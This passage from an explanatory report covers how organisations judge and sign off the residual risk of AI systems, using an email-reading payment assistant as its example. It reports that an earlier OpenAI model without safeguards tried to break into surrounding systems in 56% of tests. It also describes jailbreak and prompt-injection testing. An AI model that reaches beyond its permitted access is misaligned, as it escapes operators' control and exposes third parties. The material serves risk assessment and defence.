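Neither arrangement protects third parties. If an attacker obtains a sole trader's bank details, the insurer may compensate the firm and liability cover may compensate the trader, but the attacker still has the details. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes risk transfer and acceptance from its definition of mitigation, and Srivastava doesn't allow organisations to record either as a reduction in harm. An insurer may require a payment cap before selling a policy. The cap reduces the harm, but the firm could have installed one without the policy.

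### Narrowing the use: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. By 1 September it believed that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September, OpenAI decided to release Astra but to give only a small group of testers its advanced cybersecurity functions, with wider access for defenders to follow.

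Ordinary code can decide which accounts get the advanced functions. But other customers appear to get the same underlying model, and OpenAI relies on training and classifiers to stop it from hacking for them. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers have to catch the rest, so part of the restriction is a specific countermeasure that a new jailbreak might defeat. A clinic that removes the medicine function altogether avoids this problem.

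Restricting who may use the model also does little about actions the model takes on its own, which OpenAI treats as a separate danger. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to get into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests, so an outsider can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate.

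OpenAI warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. It also faces commercial pressure to relax the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This doesn't make the decision wrong, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and approved the release, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

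Srivastava has a useful test for restrictions of this kind. If a claim about a serious harm is still unresolved, the restriction must include a tested control outside the model that keeps that harm from reaching people. Releasing a system to only 5% of customers doesn't pass, because each of those customers still faces the same danger.

### Who may sign

NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* requires a senior official at a US federal agency to decide whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable, so that somebody is accountable for it. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, that official is the chief information officer. Tenable's *Security Authorization* reproduces an apparently older version of the rules, under which authorisation is an inherently federal responsibility, so a contractor can't authorise the system it built.

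The official also oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. This matters because a person who can neither pay for another measure nor stop the work has little choice but to accept the risk, and the engineer who found the problem often can do neither. Where serious harm is possible, Srivastava would also have someone sign who neither tested the system nor is the manager who wants to use it. A firm with a dozen employees will find that difficult, but its director can at least avoid approving her own test report.

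Whoever signs to accept a risk also accepts it for people who never see the decision. ATO Pathways, a reference site on federal authorisation, quotes the rule that officials explicitly accept risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation, as well as to their own agency. Van Lier and colleagues objected to companies accepting risks on behalf of others, and the objection applies here too. But a federal official has a stronger claim to do so than a company director, because the official answers to an elected government. The director should be able to show that the company asked the people affected, or their representatives, and what they said.

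### What the record must hold

The record should let someone who wasn't at the meeting work out what the signer knew and whether it is still true. It identifies the exact system, including the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. It includes the acceptance criteria and the date the organisation set them, to show that the criteria were set before the results were known. For each piece of evidence, it describes what the testers did and what they left out.

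The record should also list the measures the organisation rejected, with the cost of each. After a loss, rejected measures often look like obvious precautions, and the risk owner will want evidence that the organisation considered them and had a reason to reject them. The list also helps at the next review, since a measure that was too expensive may have become affordable.

If the engineer who ran the tests thinks the estimate is too low, the signer should write down the objection and the answer to it. Otherwise a later reader will assume that everyone agreed. An objection can also lead to a condition, such as another round of tests before launch.

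Finally, the record needs conditions and an expiry date. Srivastava treats an expired authorisation as no authorisation, and he requires any exception to his rules to have a reason, an approver and its own expiry date. He acknowledges that such rules check only the record. An organisation could satisfy all eight of his rules and still run an unsafe system if its tests were poor.

### Federal authorisation, the European draft and the safety case

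An organisation can use one of several existing formats instead of inventing its own. A US agency, for example, assembles an authorisation package with an executive summary, a security and privacy plan, assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones, which lists known weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. An official reads the package and decides whether to authorise the system. The current framework, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), covers information systems in general and predates prompt injection, so an agency that follows it still has to choose suitable attack tests.

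CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for providers of AI systems, prEN 18228, divides the judgement of residual risk into successive clauses on verifying the measures, evaluating each residual risk, checking that risk control is complete, and evaluating the overall residual risk. A review of the risk management follows, and the provider keeps the results in a risk management file. A note in the draft links the overall residual risk to reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, so a provider can hardly leave foreseeable attacks out of that evaluation.

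A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators first formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for the nuclear industry. A safety case for the payment assistant might start with the claim that a loss above €25,000 is unlikely in any year. Two further claims would support it, that few attacks succeed and that the cap limits the loss when one does. The evidence is the 600 emails and the 300 trials of the cap. The argument has to explain why the two claims together are enough. A critic can then challenge that explanation, for instance by asking whether one email could deceive both the model and the person who approves payments above the cap.

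| Approach | Question | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal authorisation | May this agency run this system? | A senior official | Until an end date, or under regular review |
| prEN 18228 | Is the risk of this product acceptable for its purpose? | The provider | Through the product's life cycle |
| Safety case | Does the evidence show that the system is safe enough? | The manager or regulator who reads it | From development to decommissioning |

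Feakins and colleagues criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed for advanced models. Many of these cover only the moment of release, and their argument for safety is that tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their case depends mainly on the design decisions that made a crash unlikely. In one proposed AI safety case, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case produced at the end of development can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what people have already decided.

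Ziosi and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks, so it may give false confidence about a technology whose dangers are numerous and hard to model. This is a strong objection to any case that lists the known attacks and claims to stop them all. It is weaker when the main claim is that the payment system won't pay out more than €2,000 a day, because that claim doesn't require a complete list of attacks. Even then, the case doesn't cover kinds of harm that nobody listed.

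### Adding unlike risks together

The risk owner has to judge the remaining risks together as well as one by one. This is easy when they are all measured in euros. If nobody knows how far two kinds of loss overlap, adding the two expected losses gives an upper limit on the combined expected loss. Judging risks together is much harder when one is measured in euros and another in leaked medical records.

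A common method is to give each risk a weight and add up the results. Suppose the clinic can choose between two versions of its booking assistant. Version A would lose €30,000 and leak 100 patients' records a year, and version B would lose €10,000 and leak 400 records. If the clinic counts each leaked record as a €50 loss, version B is better, with a total loss of €30,000 compared with €35,000 for version A. At €100 a record, version A is better, with a total of €40,000 compared with €50,000. The choice depends on whether the clinic counts a leaked record as a loss of more or less than about €67, a value that no test can measure.

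Another established approach is to accept an increase in one risk if the organisation achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This works when the same people bear the increased risk and benefit from the reduction, but a clinic's lower fraud losses, for example, do not help a patient whose diagnosis has leaked.

Ziosi and colleagues report that safety frameworks for advanced AI mostly deal with risks one at a time and either omit the overall judgement or leave it implicit. They also consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. For high-risk systems in the EU, it does under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, which requires each residual risk, as well as the total, to be acceptable.

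It seems best to keep a separate criterion for each kind of harm and not trade one harm against another. Srivastava does this and produces no overall score. The owner then looks for problems that appear only when the risks are considered together. For example, permission to read private files and permission to send email may each be harmless alone but dangerous in combination. One attack may also cause several harms on the same day, or the same group of people may bear most of the harms.

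Small risks can also add up. Khoo and colleagues suggest ignoring risks below a chosen level of likelihood or impact, which leaves only 10 of 38 risks in their example of a research assistant. This saves a lot of work, but if each of the 28 discarded risks had an independent 1% chance of causing harm in a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 25%. Somebody should review the discarded risks before the decision is signed.

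### What passes from provider to customer

A company that buys an AI service rarely has all the numbers in the risk formula. The provider can measure how often attacks on its model succeed, but only the customer knows what the model will do in its business, and so how much harm a successful attack would cause. A provider whose model resists 99.8% of attacks can't tell a customer whether that is good enough, because one customer may use the model to write product descriptions and another to pay invoices.

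BSI leaves customers of cloud services audited under AIC4, the German catalogue described earlier, to bear whatever residual risk the audited safeguards don't cover. It advises them to obtain both a C5 and an AIC4 report and to ask for new ones regularly, for example every year. The value of a report depends on how qualified and independent the auditor was. An AIC4 audit doesn't establish whether the service handles personal data lawfully, so the customer has to check that separately.

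This division is fair only if the provider discloses enough for the customer to judge the risk, and BSI recognises that customers usually can't evaluate a provider's safeguards for themselves. An AIC4 report should describe the service's robustness and its limits, but a customer whose language model reads strangers' text needs at least the following details:

- the model version and safeguards in the tests, and which safeguards are on by default
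- the success rate of adaptive attacks, for one attempt and for many, with the number of attempts behind each figure
- the tools the model could use during the tests
- known weaknesses, and harms that nobody tested for
- prompt notice of changes to the model and of incidents at other customers

US agencies can rely on another organisation's work through an "authorization to use". Under NIST's rules, as quoted by the software company Rise8, one organisation accepts the information in another's existing authorisation package. This avoids repeating tests, but the evidence applies only as far as the two uses match. If the provider tested the model without a payment tool, a customer that adds one has to test the model with it.

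A single provider's failure can also affect many customers at once. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), gives the example of a compromised data supplier that disrupts several public services. Each service might have accepted its own share of that risk without anyone considering the total. Although BSI settles whether the provider or the customer is accountable for a residual risk, the person harmed may be a patient or job applicant who has no contract with either.

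### When to review the decision

If an authorisation has an expiry date, the system stops when everyone forgets to review it. Srivastava adds that the authorisation must not outlast the evidence it depends on, so a test that is valid for six months can't support a two-year acceptance. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* explains that US agencies may instead use ongoing authorisation, which replaces the end date with reviews at a set frequency. This suits an agency with good monitoring and staff who keep to the timetable. A small firm is probably safer with an end date, because without one a missed review would leave the system running.

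Scheduled reviews alone are too slow to deal with attacks. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that point-in-time audits can't keep pace with AI agents, and NCSC-IE warns that new vulnerabilities can emerge after deployment. Certain events should therefore reopen the decision immediately.

| Event | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The chance that an attack succeeds | The adaptive attack test |
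| New tool or permission | The worst action open to an attacker | The assumed-compromise test |
| Published attack on similar systems | The success rate and the number of attempts | The attack test, with the new technique |
| Successful attack or near miss | Any estimate that the event contradicts | Tests of the measures that failed |
| Changed setting in a cap or monitor | The limit on the harm | The test of that measure |

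These events are useful only if somebody notices them. NCSC-IE surveyed Irish public bodies and found that few had monitoring designed for AI. A company that uses a hosted model may not know that the provider has updated it, unless the contract requires notice or lets the company stay on a fixed version.

An event may require a firm to review only some of its evidence. Srivastava's scheme records which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on. By default, a major change to an essential part invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a new test, and a patch requires only that a person confirm the evidence still holds. If the firm replaced the payment assistant's model, it would have to repeat the 600-email test, but the 300 trials of the cap would remain valid because the payment system hadn't changed. This is a practical advantage of threat-independent measures, since a firm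 may change its model several times a year. Small changes can still accumulate without triggering a test. Srivastava's scheme doesn't model this, so he advises organisations to set a limit on them.

#### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

EU law makes part of the review compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system. CEN-CENELEC's definition, adapted from the Act, describes this as collecting and reviewing experience with systems in use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. As adopted in 2024, it generally gives them up to 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

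Serious incidents also include serious harm to people's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. An attack that a spending cap stopped at €2,000 would be unlikely to qualify, but the risk owner still needs to know about it. An organisation's own list of events should therefore be wider than the legal list.

### The payment assistant's record

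The firm's managing director signs for the assistant, rather than the finance manager, who wants to use it and helps to check its payments. The director has no estimate of how often an email could make the assistant reveal a supplier's bank details, because nobody has tested for this. The firm can therefore still set a criterion before it sees any results, and it decides that no bank details may leave through the assistant. Until somebody has tested whether the assistant meets this criterion, it may not send email or other messages outside the firm.

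| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept the payment function. Block all outgoing messages from the assistant. |
| Signed | Managing director, 1 February 2027 |
| System | Assistant 1.3, with a fixed model version, filter 2.1 and the attached list of permissions |
| Criteria for the firm's losses | Set before testing: expected loss of at most €20,000 a year, and at most a 5% yearly chance of a single loss above €25,000 |
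| Criterion for suppliers | Set before any test for leaks: no bank details leave through the assistant |
| Evidence | 6 of 600 adaptive emails succeeded (upper bound 2%). The cap held in 300 trials (upper bound 1%). The bookkeeper found 10 of 10 false payments. |
| Estimate | At 200 attempts a year, an expected loss of at most €9,920 and a 3.9% chance of a large loss |
| Limits of the evidence | The 200 attempts are a guess. Confidence that both bounds hold may be only 90%. Nobody has tested the weekly comparison with delivery records. There is no estimate for leaked bank details. |
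| Measures rejected | A better filter, because proving it good enough would take almost 11,700 failed attacks. A cap of €1,000, because it would save at most €3,960 a year and cost €4,800 in extra checking. |
| Dissent | The IT manager objected that, with 95% confidence in both bounds together, the chance of a large loss is 5.1%, which fails. |
| Conditions | The assistant starts only after another 100 trials of the cap without a failure. A bookkeeper checks its payments every 24 hours. |
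| Review at once | After 250 attempts in any 12 months, a successful attack, a failure of the cap, a relevant published attack, or a change to the model or its permissions |
| Expires | 31 July 2027 |

The IT manager's objection delays the launch by about three weeks. The director could have overruled him, since the firm had never required 95% confidence in both bounds together, but the extra trials cost little and address his concern.

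The assistant would fail the 5% criterion at about 256 attempts a year, so the record sets a review at 250. When the count reaches 250, the assistant stops paying invoices until the director decides whether to renew the acceptance. At that point, the bounds are an expected loss of €12,400 and a 4.9% chance of a large loss, which still meet both criteria. If attackers were making 1,000 attempts a year, the count would reach 250 in about three months. Without the review, the bounds for the whole year would be an expected loss of €49,600 and an 18% chance of a large loss. The firm would then need a lower cap or a better filter. More trials of the cap wouldn't help, because at that rate the assistant would fail the first criterion even if the cap worked perfectly.

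The firm can count only the attempts it notices. Its filter flagged 480 of the 600 test emails, or 80%, so the firm treats 200 flagged emails as 250 attempts. But if attackers find a wording that the filter misses, the number of flagged emails may fall as the danger rises, so the firm can't rely on the count alone to decide when to review.
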